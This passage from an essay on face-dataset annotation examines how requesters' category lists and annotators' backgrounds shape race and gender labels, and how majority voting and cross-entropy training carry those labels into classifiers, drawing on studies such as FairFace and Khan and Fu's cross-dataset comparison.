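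Having their work reviewed adds to the pressure on annotators to accept the requester's categories. At the Buenos Aires company, doubts went up the hierarchy to the requester, and other companies have similar hierarchies. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes two Indian annotation centres where senior annotators served as quality check and quality assurance analysts on each project. Some large requesters give the same images to several companies and compare the results. Nati, the Buenos Aires analyst, worked as an annotator and then a reviewer before joining the quality department, so the people who enforce the instructions may have spent years learning to follow them.

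Software on the platforms checks workers by showing them the same item again to see whether they repeat their answer, by comparing their answers with existing labels, and by comparing them with other workers' answers and treating the most common one as correct. Workers' groups therefore circulate guides that help members answer as the majority does. A worker who thinks a face looks Indian but expects most people to choose "Asian" would sensibly choose "Asian" too. If three such workers choose the same label, that is weak evidence that they saw the face the same way.

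Since quality in this industry means meeting the requester's expectations, an annotator who rejects a category can't appeal to accuracy. Academic researchers sometimes use a similar definition. In the interview guide for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a "mismatch" is when an annotator provides a label that the researcher wouldn't want for the data, though the guide also includes questions about the cause and allows for unclear instructions. Eva pointed out that two people can disagree about exactly where a scratch on a car is. Uniform labels are useful because a model can't learn much from annotators who each follow their own rule, but a rule for ethnicity can be wrong even if every annotator follows it.

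Deadlines give annotators their own reason to prefer a short list of categories. Several annotators, especially in Sofia, told Miceli and colleagues that they struggled to finish on time and that clear instructions and fewer categories made the work easier. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India for *Whose AI Dream?* and found that companies commonly raised the daily target as soon as annotators could meet it. A list with a Middle Eastern category, a mixed category and a place for comments would describe people better but take longer to use, and the Sofia freelancers were paid per picture.

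Finally, annotators often don't know what the labels are for. In another project Ali managed, annotators outlined damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. Eva had a vague idea that the client worked for insurance companies. Ali didn't know why the client wanted the outlines and hadn't asked, because the instructions normally contained everything the team needed. Tech Policy Press reports that who is buying data work is often unknown too. Without this information, annotators can't judge whether a category suits the product, and it is natural to assume that the requester has a good reason for it. Someone who knew the purpose of the face project might have asked why a phone needs a person's ethnicity to recognise them, but Eva knew the purpose and still obeyed, so information alone wouldn't have been enough.

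Poverty and lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation either. All 25 Indian annotators had degrees in technology or engineering, and most had full-time jobs. Wang and colleagues still concluded that the interests and priorities of people above them dictated the annotators' work. Their wording closely follows that of Miceli and colleagues, whose analysis they knew, but they conducted their own interviews. Most of these annotators labelled images for self-driving cars, so the study supports the general account of hierarchy but provides little evidence about race.

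### Instructions that made no sense to the workers

The annotators in Sofia called their categories obvious, but many of the Latin American workers whom Miceli and Posada interviewed did not. The task that offered five races and "Ambiguous" made little sense to them, because a US company had written it with American racial categories in mind. Other American instructions defined "foreign language" as any language except English and gave only US Postal Service vehicles as examples of a "mail truck". Miceli and Posada suspect that, to limit their legal risk, requesters use the categories protected by American law, which leave out groups such as castes that face discrimination elsewhere.

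A worker called Gonzalo, who had trouble with a task on hateful posts, disagreed with the requesters about what counted as hateful. He said they wouldn't regard a sentence telling someone to kick Latinos out as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently, and that they marked answers as wrong if they didn't match their own view.

Some training discouraged such judgement from the start. Cecilia, who worked for the platform that ran "boot camps", remembered being told there "to think like a machine and not like a human". The trainers said, for example, that if a worker labels a police car as an ordinary car and a self-driving vehicle then crashes into it, the mistake is the worker's. The warning is reasonable for police cars, but it also teaches workers that they will be blamed for departing from the instructions.

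Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, call this kind of behaviour "performative alignment": workers who fear they won't be paid suppress their own cultural understanding and guess what the requester wants. The term is useful, but the review adds little independent evidence. It covers 346 papers but cites only three for this point, and Posada co-wrote it.

The way the researchers found their interviewees could explain why the Latin American workers seem more critical of the categories than the Middle Eastern refugees. In Sofia, the founder proposed them. In Venezuela, Miceli and Posada recruited through workers' groups on Facebook and Discord, where members warn each other about faulty tasks and unreliable requesters. Those groups probably attract people who are readier to criticise a task. The Venezuelans were also speaking their own language to an interviewer who shared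 it.

### Symbolic power

Miceli and colleagues explain what they saw using the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that come to seem legitimate and part of the natural order. Bourdieu calls the imposed classifications arbitrary, meaning that no natural principle dictates them. They aren't random, because they reflect the interests of whoever is dominant at that time and place. The imposition works only if people recognise the authority as legitimate and don't see that its classification could have been different.

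Miceli and colleagues found two kinds of naturalisation at the annotation companies. Annotators mostly took the labels to be correct and self-evident. They also took for granted that managers and clients had the authority to decide what was correct, so they brought doubts to a superior more often than they discussed them with one another. The two beliefs support each other, because annotators who trust the client have no reason to examine the labels, and labels that seem obvious give them no reason to doubt the client. Miceli and colleagues don't think that clients intend any harm, or that standard categories are harmful in themselves. They also acknowledge that the hierarchy gave annotators guidance, and that some felt overwhelmed without it.

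The account explains better than payment does why the annotators in Sofia stayed silent. A freelancer who needs money has a reason to comply, but could still have asked Ali, a fellow annotator, how to label a Middle Eastern face. Ali said nobody asked him anything.

It is less clear that the requester made male and female seem like natural categories. The annotators had presumably divided people that way all their lives, so the email only repeated what they already believed. Bourdieu's theory can allow for that, since schools, governments and families also impose classifications, but then the requester is passing on a category rather than creating one. The requester probably did introduce "Afroamerican", since it is hard to imagine that refugees in Bulgaria used the word for Black people in general before a client told them to.

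The Latin American workers are a harder case for the theory, because they obeyed without finding the labels natural. Miceli and Posada, who draw on Michel Foucault instead of Bourdieu, argue that these workers have come to accept as normal that the client is always right. That may be true of some of them. But if accepting either the labels or the client's authority counts as naturalisation, almost any obedient worker will confirm the theory. Fear of losing the income would explain Gonzalo's behaviour more simply. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to see what workers do when nobody checks their answers and their pay is safe. Annotators do sometimes depart from instructions, so the requester's authority has limits.

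### Is the deference deserved?

Smart and colleagues write that the requester is "granted the epistemic authority" to define race and gender categories, which leaves open whether annotators have good reason to grant it. When Miceli and Posada asked workers at the Argentine company what they did when unsure, most said they would follow the requester, because requesters "know exactly what kind of system they are developing". That knowledge is a good reason to let the requester decide what to record. Whether it is also a reason to believe the requester about the people in the pictures depends on what makes deference reasonable.

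In *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski proposes that I am justified in believing something on another person's authority if I conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to give me a belief that survives my own careful reflection than working it out myself. A thermometer can meet this condition too. If it reads 5 degrees, I believe 5, and I would have believed 15 if it had read 15. My reason for believing the reading is the same whichever number appears, which is sensible because the number depends on the temperature.

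Eva mentioned a project with satellite images that the requester had gathered itself, which strengthened the company's impression that the requester knew best how to interpret them. Suppose an annotator can't tell whether a grey rectangle in one of these images is a greenhouse or a car park. The requester may know where and when the satellite took the picture, and may have records of what stands there, so the annotator has good reason to expect the requester's answer to be more reliable than a guess. But a requester that had bought the images in bulk and never compared them with the ground would know little more than the annotator.

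The requester who listed the ethnicities was in a weaker position. It probably had only the pictures, which the annotators had too. If it had asked the people in them how they identify, it would hardly have needed annotators to look at their faces. The annotators may even have been better at judging some faces, since a person who grew up in Damascus has probably seen far more Middle Eastern faces than whoever wrote the email. The comparison with the thermometer also fails, because there is no sign that the number or names of the ethnicities depended on any facts about the people in the pictures. If the email had listed five ethnicities, or fifteen, the annotators would presumably have used those.

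Beyond this test, Zagzebski's full theory holds that the authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) objects that this yields problematic results, and annotation supplies an example. An annotator who recognised a man as Kurdish from his clothes would have to set that knowledge aside as soon as the requester called him Caucasian. But the difference between the satellite images and the ethnicity list depends only on who is more likely to be right, so this objection doesn't affect it.

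A defender of the annotators could reply that the test concerns what they conscientiously judge, and they knew almost nothing about the requester. They could honestly have supposed that a technology company had consulted experts before it wrote the list. If so, their lack of information made their deference reasonable, even though the requester hadn't earned it. This defence doesn't cover Eva, who had doubts about the project, or Gonzalo, who thought the requester was wrong. Both did what the requester wanted, but a contract or a threat can make people comply without changing their beliefs.

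Deferring to the requester causes a further problem when annotators label observed race, which is how a face looks to an onlooker. The annotator is the onlooker, and nobody else knows better how the face looks to them. If annotators report what they think the requester would say, the labels reflect the requester's presumed opinion instead of how the faces look to the annotators.

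## How far do annotators' own judgements shape the labels?

Ali said that none of the annotators in Sofia asked him about a face. If so, the annotators, not the client, decided which of the seven ethnicities in the client's email to assign to each person. Another team with the same email and photographs might have given the client different labels.

Requesters fix the list of categories, but annotators decide which faces to label "Latino". This seriously weakens the view that requesters determine the labels. Annotators can accept a list completely and still apply it in their own way, so the deference that Miceli and colleagues observed doesn't settle how much annotators influence the labels.

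### What workers bring to the task

In their 2025 study *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collect and label images for computer vision. They concluded that the workers' positionality affected both collection and labelling whenever the work involved identity concepts, such as demographic categories or items of clothing.

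If a client asks for pictures of formal dresses, one worker may include saris and another may not, without either misreading the instructions. Scheuerman and colleagues put the word "biases" in quotation marks because such differences go beyond correct and incorrect answers. They also found that social biases can result when the client's instructions don't explicitly address positionality. The client is then partly responsible, because the workers are filling a gap in the instructions. Other people's viewpoints also get into the data. Scheuerman and colleagues describe a web of people with positions of their own, which at a company like the one in Buenos Aires would presumably include the reviewers and team leaders.

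They propose "positional (il)legibility", which accepts positionality as part of any classification, in place of bias reduction that assumes a single correct answer. Roughly, a label is legible if users of the dataset can tell whose viewpoint it reflects. A "Latino" label in FairFace isn't legible in this sense, because it doesn't show where the workers who chose it lived. Cambo and Gergle (2022) had already made a similar proposal, "model positionality", which asks data scientists to disclose their own social and cultural context and that of their annotators.

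In cases covered by Munir and colleagues' review, annotators from a region often flagged "exaggerated" depictions of it as harmful, while outsiders could label the same depictions "representative". Annotators were also more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. These cases concern harm, though, and people can disagree about whether a joke about a man is offensive even when they agree that he looks Black.

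Interviews and observation can show how a worker's background influences a decision, but not how many labels would change if other people did the work. Measuring that requires having different people classify the same faces, which researchers who study racial perception have done.

### Which faces observers disagree about

In *What is socially constructed about race*, researchers showed faces to people in Japan, Sweden and the United States and compared their answers with how the people in the pictures had identified themselves. The answers matched this often:

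| Respondents in | Asian faces | Black faces | Latino faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 87% | 55% | 33% | 96% |
| Sweden | 93% | 78% | 47% | 97% |
| United States | 92% | 81% | 52% | 93% |

A requester who needed labels for the White and Asian faces could have hired in any of the three countries and received nearly the same dataset. For the Black faces the country mattered a great deal, and 22.5% of the answers in Japan were "Latino". The Latino faces divided people everywhere. Respondents in Sweden took them for Middle Eastern 42.1% of the time, against about a quarter in the other two countries, perhaps because far more people in Sweden have family from the Middle East than from Latin America. (With "mixed" answers included, the published shares for Latino faces come to slightly over 100% in Sweden and the United States, so they may count some answers twice.)

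The differences between the countries are differences in observed race itself, although a mismatch here isn't an error in observed race. These differences also support the suspicion that "Latino" means different things to different annotators, which would help explain FairFace's poor results on Latino faces.

*One Label, One Billion Faces* cites earlier research to argue that the race an annotator assigns depends substantially on the annotator's background, and that observers agree less about faces that are neither White nor Black. The Latino faces fit this pattern, but the Asian faces don't, and one likely reason is that "Asian" is a very broad category. Thorup and Chang, in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts* (2016), asked people to identify the national origin of Asian faces. Asian participants did significantly better than chance, while Caucasian participants performed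 at about chance.

The Sofia client asked for this distinction by listing Chinese, Japanese and Korean as separate categories. Nobody tested the company's workers, most of whom were from the Middle East. If they had as little practice with East Asian faces as Thorup and Chang's Caucasian participants, many of those labels were guesses, even though Ali thought the task was easy. The annotators' background would have mattered much less if the list had a single "Asian" category. So the requester's list partly determines how much the annotators' own judgement matters.

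Annotators' own race can also affect where they draw the line between two categories. *The Development of White-Asian Categorization* reports that White adults rated faces as somewhat more Asian, on average, than Asian adults did. The samples were small, and the researchers advise caution. One explanation they consider is that people tend to exclude ambiguous cases from their own group. If so, White annotators would label more of a dataset's faces "Asian" than Asian annotators would.

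Prejudice can also affect the labels. Hugenberg and Bodenhausen found that people who scored higher on an indirect measure of prejudice were more likely to classify a racially ambiguous face as Black if its expression was hostile. The multiracial expansion of the *Chicago Face Database* offers some support, because the more observers perceived a multiracial face as Black, the angrier and more threatening they tended to find it. That is only a correlation, so the perceived anger may have affected the racial judgement or the other way round. If expression does affect the label, annotators could assign the same person different races in different photographs.

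### Where annotators agree

Some datasets show almost no disagreement. For *SynPAIN* (2025), a collection of artificial faces with and without expressions of pain, two annotators judged every image independently. They always agreed on gender. For race, one annotator's answers matched the dataset's labels in 93% of cases and the other's in 90.5%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

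Those figures may make annotators look more interchangeable than they are, because the faces were generated. If the developers made them to represent particular groups, they are likely to be typical of those groups. Ordinary pictures are harder to label. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), three workers judged the people in each picture, and their agreement on ethnicity was only moderate.

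All three workers agreed on the gender label for 92.5% of the people, with a kappa of 0.89. This is the best evidence that individual annotators hardly affect gender labels, since almost any three workers would have produced the same ones. But the workers could choose only between two genders and "unsure", while the researchers' question about the workers' own gender offered man, woman, nonbinary and other options. The agreement shows that people read appearance in a similar way when given two genders to choose from, but not that they would still agree if given four, or that the people in the pictures would agree with the labels.

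Some requesters ask for skin tone to avoid race, but annotators may bring race back in. In *Skin Deep* (2023), people agreed more about skin tone when they saw portraits, and the researchers suspected that the portraits gave clues to the person's race and ethnicity. If so, some annotators decide someone's race first and then choose a shade to match. The higher agreement would then come from a shared stereotype, but a requester could easily mistake that agreement for accuracy.

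### What requesters do about the differences

Many requesters know that annotators' judgements differ. For *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang interviewed 16 machine learning practitioners and surveyed 44. The practitioners had nuanced views about annotator diversity but rarely considered it when designing datasets. Wang (2023), in a summary with the same title, explains that they often chose annotators by language or location and seldom considered what the annotators knew from experience. Many also believed that certain tasks had definite answers and that training could teach annotators to be objective.

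Some of their reasons were practical. They hired through outside platforms that told them little about the workers, and they had deadlines and limited budgets. Legal and privacy rules also made it hard to collect personal information, though workers don't always object to giving it. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter* (2023), a study of how people rate offensive comments, more than 95% of participants filled in a questionnaire about their background.

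In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 52 requesters on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, of whom 38 wanted data for research and 14 for commercial products. Many thought of the workers as the general public, and one had "no idea" who they were. Requesters wanted good data and worried about "bad actors", but none described an individual worker as good. They became interested in who the workers were only when the data disappointed them.

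To keep bad actors out, requesters commonly set a minimum approval rating, the share of a worker's past submissions that other requesters have accepted. One required 95%, another 98% and a third 99%. After the task, some ran the same checks as the platforms and rejected answers that differed from the majority's or from labels they had made themselves. Neither comparison can distinguish a worker who sees a face differently from one who clicked at random.

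These two filters probably reinforce each other, because a rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, which the next requester uses to decide whom to admit. Workers who often see faces differently from the majority would gradually lose access to tasks, and the remaining workers would agree more. This is an inference from the rules, and confirming it would require following the rejected workers and finding out why they answered as they did.

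Requesters need some protection, because some workers choose the same answer every time. Many requesters already use a better tool, the attention check, such as a question that tells the worker which answer to select. It catches people who aren't reading, without penalising anyone for an opinion about a face.

Most of these requesters were academics, and the interviewers, mainly students on a methods course, found many of them through personal contacts. The study is therefore better evidence about university laboratories than about companies like the Sofia client.

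*FACET* made an unusual effort to diversify its annotators, recruiting in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan and aiming for roughly equal numbers from each. The numbers ended up unequal because the share of people who passed the training varied by region. If some people failed because they saw skin tones differently from the trainers, rather than because they drew boxes badly, the training removed some of the diversity that the recruitment was meant to provide.

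### Is the agreement forced?

Munir and colleagues think much of the agreement in labelled data is forced. Requesters measure quality by how much annotators agree, and the easiest way to raise agreement is to drop the annotators or labels that don't fit. They then treat the higher agreement as evidence that the labels are true. Munir and colleagues call this the "consensus trap". They trace it to the "noisy sensor" fallacy, the idea that an annotator is an instrument that measures a true value with some error.

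If people in Stockholm think a man looks Middle Eastern and people in Chicago think he looks Latino, there is no single true observed race behind their answers, as there is a single temperature behind ten thermometer readings in a room. Averaging makes sense for the thermometers but not for these judgements. A single label hides the disagreement, as it did for the people in MORPH with conflicting records.

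The best figures on annotators' influence come from text. Munir and colleagues cite work on "jury learning", in which a developer chooses the mix of people whose judgements a model should follow. Changing that mix altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter*, 262 people made 13,036 judgements of how offensive comments were. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.6 points higher than Hispanic participants did, on a scale where the baseline was about 2. Men's and women's ratings hardly differed, so balancing the annotators by sex but not race would have missed the larger difference.

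Some disagreement between annotators is still error, and Munir and colleagues could be clearer about how to tell which. They call standard accuracy scores "hallucinations" because these assume a single truth. Yet they also recommend people with lived experience, who they say are more accurate than paid crowdworkers at specialised tasks. These claims can both be right if some tasks have correct answers and others don't, but then requesters who believe a task is objective are sometimes right.

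More judgements per item would help to separate regional differences from inconsistency in one person's judgements. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) describes how Aroyo and colleagues collected far more ratings of each conversation than usual from annotators in two regions. Ratings differed between the regions, and one person's judgement wasn't necessarily stable when they saw the same content again. With three annotators per face, a requester can't tell which kind of variation they are seeing.

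Ding Wang co-wrote the review by Munir and colleagues and both studies of requesters, and Kapania also worked on the review, so the three works are less independent than they look. The experiments on face perception come from other researchers and are stronger evidence that annotators' backgrounds matter.

### Who decides what

The requester chooses the pictures as well as the list of categories. *One Label, One Billion Faces* points out that a category such as "Asian" covers billions of people, while a dataset contains only tens of thousands of faces. "Asian" can therefore mean quite different things in two datasets, even if all their annotators think alike. The requester, or the company it hires, also chooses the annotators and decides what training they must pass.

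Annotators decide which category each face goes in. Replacing them would change very little for a face that nearly everyone sees as White, but their judgement matters for Latino faces, racially ambiguous faces and fine distinctions such as Korean versus Japanese. The requester normally also chooses the rule for combining the annotators' answers, which determines whether anyone can see that they disagreed.

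A man who calls himself Latino may look Middle Eastern to many people in Sweden. If Swedish annotators label his picture using FairFace's list, some will choose "Latino" and others "Middle Eastern", and the rule will keep one answer or discard the picture. If they use the Sofia list, which has no "Middle Eastern" category, many will have to choose "Latino" or "Caucasian" instead. The annotators' background affects the label in both cases, but only FairFace's list lets them record that he looks Middle Eastern to them.

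Requesters can also increase or reduce annotators' influence through the design of the task. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested AXLE, a tool that uses an AI model to draw out annotators' relevant experience. The annotators' labels became more varied, and their reasons referred more often to their own experience. The study was small, with 104 participants and 30 deliberately difficult artificial items, and the model may have supplied some of what the annotators said. Annotators have less influence when they check labels that a model has already suggested. Munir and colleagues report that this arrangement is increasingly common, and that annotators tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more work.

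None of these studies varied both the category list and the annotators for the same set of photographs, so we can't tell which changes more labels. The face perception experiments may also overstate annotators' influence in paid work. Workers whose pay depends on matching the majority have a strong reason to guess what a client would say about a face, and a survey respondent in Japan has none. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving the same faces to two groups of annotators and paying only one group for agreement.

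## How do the categories pass from the labels into a trained model?

A developer training a classifier receives photographs paired with labels such as "Latino", usually without knowing why the annotators chose those labels. The developer gives the model one output for each category on the requester's list, then adjusts the model until its answers resemble the labels. The model can therefore only answer with categories from that list, and it learns from the labels which one to assign to a particular face.

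### One output for each category

Face classifiers are usually neural networks, which use a long series of calculations to turn the numbers in a digital photograph into a score for each category. Developers often start from a network someone else trained. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) took five existing networks and replaced the final layers with new ones ending in two outputs, because their labels were male and female. If the labels had been the ethnicities in the Sofia email, the same networks would have had seven outputs.

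The scores can be any numbers, so a last step called softmax converts them into probabilities. If the score for category $k$ is $z_k$ and the list has $K$ categories, the probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The model gives every photograph, even one with no person in it, seven probabilities, one for each ethnicity in the email. Each probability is above zero, and together they sum to 1. The model's answer is normally the category with the largest probability. It cannot answer "Samoan" for a photograph of a Samoan woman, because that is not one of the seven categories. It also cannot give every category a very low probability, because the largest of seven numbers that sum to 1 is at least 1/7.

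When a model splits a total score of 1 between two categories, the higher score is at least 0.5. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) reports that in commercial services that classify faces, the score for the chosen gender never fell below 0.5. A score just above 0.5 means that the model scored the two genders almost equally, though it may sound like moderate confidence.

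Developers can withhold a network's low-probability answers. This avoids some bad guesses, but it doesn't show which category was missing, and a network sometimes assigns a high probability to a category for a face unlike any in its training data.

A classifier can also assign several labels at once. The image-labelling services that Scheuerman and colleagues examined appear to score each of thousands of labels separately, as present or absent, so the scores needn't sum to 1. One service, Clarifai, gave a picture of a young woman beside a statue 0.91 for "boy" and 0.904 for "girl". A race classifier that worked this way could label someone both White and Asian, but it could still only use labels on its list.

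General-purpose AI models can answer in words outside a fixed list of categories, but a developer can restrict them to a list in the prompt. For *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to put each face in exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other.

### Why the model reproduces the label frequencies

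The developer measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, usually with the cross-entropy loss. For one photograph with label $y$, the loss is $-\ln p_y$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that label. The loss is 0 if the probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training software changes the model's internal numbers in small steps to lower the average loss over all the photographs.

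Suppose some faces are so alike that the network gives them all the same probabilities, and annotators gave label $k$ to a fraction $q_k$ of them. The average loss on these faces is

$$L(p) = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

The loss is lowest when the probabilities equal the label frequencies. The proof uses the fact that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for any positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Taking the sums over the categories that annotators used,

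$$L(p) - L(q) = -\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} \;\ge\; -\sum_k q_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_k p_k \;\ge\; 0$$

So the loss is lowest when $p = q$. If 60% of the labels are "Caucasian", the best prediction for "Caucasian" is 0.60. The best prediction depends only on how often annotators chose each label, not on the people in the photographs. It is the same whether or not the annotators were right, and whether or not the list included a right answer.

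Real networks only approximate this minimum. A large network may also memorise each label by using some detail of the photograph to tell similar faces apart, which makes its predictions for new faces harder to foresee.

### A hundred faces that fit no category

Suppose annotators use the Sofia list, which has no Middle Eastern category, to label a hundred photographs of similar Middle Eastern faces. They label 60 Caucasian, 25 Indian and 15 Latino. The model's best prediction for another such face is then 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, with almost nothing for the other four ethnicities, and the average loss is about 0.94. A more confident model that predicted 0.98 for Caucasian and 0.01 each for Indian and Latino would have a loss of about 1.85, because 40 of the faces have a label it gave a probability of only 0.01.

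That model learns from every label, but many developers use only one label per face, chosen by majority vote. Suppose three annotators judge each face independently, and each chooses Caucasian, Indian or Latino with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. "Caucasian" then gets at least two votes for about 65% of the faces, "Indian" for 16% and "Latino" for 6%, while 13.5% get three different answers. Under FairFace's rule, three more annotators judge those faces, and the developer discards the ones that get three different answers again, about 2% of all the faces. The table gives the labels of the remaining faces, which are also the model's best predictions.

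| Labels used for training | Caucasian | Indian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every individual label | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Majority of three annotators | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Most common answer of 100 annotators | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Hiring more annotators normally makes a dataset more reliable. Here it turns a weak preference among three poor options into apparent certainty.

All three models would still answer "Caucasian", so keeping every label makes no difference to someone who sees only the answer. It helps a developer who inspects the probabilities, because if the model consistently splits its probability over three categories for a group of faces, the list may be missing a category. The developer would have to look at the pictures to be sure, since annotators also disagree about categories that are on the list.

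Majority voting remains common. For *Fairness is in the details* (2025), three annotators decided both ethnicity and gender by vote, and the researchers acknowledge that the only gender options were men and women. For *AI-Face* (2024), when all the annotators disagreed about a face, they discussed it using the annotation guidelines. This avoids discarding the face, but it means the requester's guidelines influence the cases in which annotators' own judgements differed most. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) uses FairFace's voted labels and replaces "Black" with "black-annotated" throughout, as a reminder that onlookers supplied the labels.

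### How scoring hides the problem

Developers usually score a model against labels that use the same category list and come from the same annotators as its training labels. Suppose a model answers "Caucasian" for each of a hundred faces. It is right 60% of the time against the individual labels, 75% against the majority vote of three annotators, and 100% against the vote of a hundred. The model and the faces are the same each time, but the score rises because voting discards the labels that disagree with the majority.

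Averaging hides the problem in another way. Imagine a developer who checks a gender classifier separately on each ethnic group. Faces that fit no category make up 10% of those labelled Caucasian, and the classifier gets the gender wrong for 30% of them. For the other 90% the error rate is 5%. The reported error for Caucasian faces is

$$0.10 \times 30\% + 0.90 \times 5\% = 7.5\%$$

A reader would probably take 7.5% as typical of everyone in the group. If the people who don't fit the group well had a separate category, the report would show 5% and 30%, and someone might ask why the two figures differ.

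A developer can also remove such faces from the test. *Improving Bias in Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) excluded the "Others" category of UTKFace, an older face dataset, from its evaluation "due to ambiguity", so its error rates omit any mistakes the model makes on those faces.

Checks on the quality of the labels have a similar weakness. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, labelled faces in 16,256 images as Asian, Black, Indian or White and as one of two sexes. They checked the labels by comparing each face with the faces most similar to it. Like the recheck of FairFace's labels, this can find an annotator's occasional mistake but not a consistent one. If annotators had labelled every Middle Eastern face White, each of those faces would resemble others with the same label.

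### Four datasets with the same four races

A classifier picks up the labelling habits in its training data, so researchers can use classifiers to compare datasets. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu did this with four datasets: FairFace, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) and LAOFIW. The datasets nominally share four racial categories: Black, White, Asian and Indian (or South Asian). Khan and Fu merged FairFace's East and Southeast Asian categories. The number of FairFace faces they used is close to the total for the five labels other than Latino and Middle Eastern, so they seem to have left those two groups out. If so, the experiment excludes many of the faces that a four-race list fits worst, and probably makes the datasets look more alike than they are.

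They trained a separate network of the same type on 80% of each dataset, using cross-entropy loss, and tested each one on the remaining 20% of its own dataset and on the other three datasets.

| Trained on | Faces | People | Accuracy on its own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 0.903 | 0.722 |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 0.857 | 0.810 |
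| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 0.809 | 0.765 |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 0.930 | 0.808 |

Classifiers tested on datasets other than their own scored well above 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing at random among four races. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets share a core set of rules for assigning race. Every classifier was still less accurate on other datasets than on its own.

The large fall in accuracy for BFW probably overstates the difference in labelling. BFW has 25 photographs of each person on average, and Khan and Fu describe splitting the dataset into training and test sets by face rather than by person. The classifier may therefore have trained on other photographs of the people in its BFW test set. The same applies to RFW. For FairFace and LAOFIW, which have one photograph per person, accuracy fell by only about 5%. Some datasets are also harder to classify. The FairFace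 classifier did better on RFW (0.870) than on FairFace itself, and the other three classifiers all did worst on FairFace.

### Rules or pictures?

A classifier can do badly on another dataset because annotators there labelled similar faces differently, or because the dataset contains kinds of faces that it has never seen. To find out which, Khan and Fu measured how often classifiers agree with each other, using Fleiss' kappa:

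$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P$ is the share of pairs of classifiers that give the same answer, averaged over all the faces, and $P_e$ is the share expected to agree by chance. If three of four classifiers answer "Asian" and one answers "Indian", three of the six possible pairs agree, so that face contributes 0.5 to the average. If the classifiers use all four categories equally often, $P_e$ is 0.25. If $P$ is 0.85, kappa is then (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.80.

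Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts, with nobody in BFW or RFW appearing in more than one part, and trained a classifier on each. They then measured how well the three classifiers from one dataset agreed about the faces in another, and compared this with the agreement among the four classifiers trained on the full datasets. If disagreement came mainly from a lack of training pictures, the classifiers trained on a third of the data should have agreed less.

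Classifiers trained on the same dataset agreed with each other more, on average, than the four trained on different datasets. On BFW's faces, for example, the average kappa was 0.716 for classifiers from the same dataset and 0.673 for the mixed group. Across the four sets of faces, same-dataset agreement was between 2.6% and 9.4% higher. The exception was LAOFIW, whose three classifiers always agreed less than the mixed group, perhaps because each was trained on only about 3,300 faces. Khan and Fu take the overall result as evidence that the datasets have conflicting rules for assigning race.

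The test shows that the size of the datasets isn't the main problem, but the selection of pictures could still be. If RFW has no Ethiopian faces, neither does any third of it. All three classifiers would then have started from the same pretrained network and learned from similar pictures, so they might well classify an Ethiopian face the same way. A classifier trained on another dataset without Ethiopians might classify that face differently, even if both groups of annotators would have given it the same label.

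In the datasets with several photographs of each person, Khan and Fu also counted how often the four classifiers gave that person's most frequent label. Some people received the same label in nearly every photograph, while others received conflicting labels in many. For the second group, a better photograph probably wouldn't make the labels agree.

### Agreement by race and by ethnic group

The four classifiers agreed most on faces labelled Black (average kappa 0.78), followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.645) and White (0.615). The order varied between datasets. In LAOFIW, agreement was almost as high for White faces (0.75) as for Black faces (0.76), while White faces in FairFace had the lowest value of all, 0.44.

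The low agreement about White faces is surprising, because respondents in Japan, Sweden and the United States identified White faces more accurately than almost any others. However, the two studies used different faces and measured different things. A White category in a large dataset can include Icelanders, Sardinians and people whom annotators put there because no other category fit better. Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets contain a narrower range of Black and Asian faces.

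To test this, they collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, with two groups from each region linked to a race. They selected the pictures manually from photos of public figures, festivals and travel.

| Ethnic group | Faces | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
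| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

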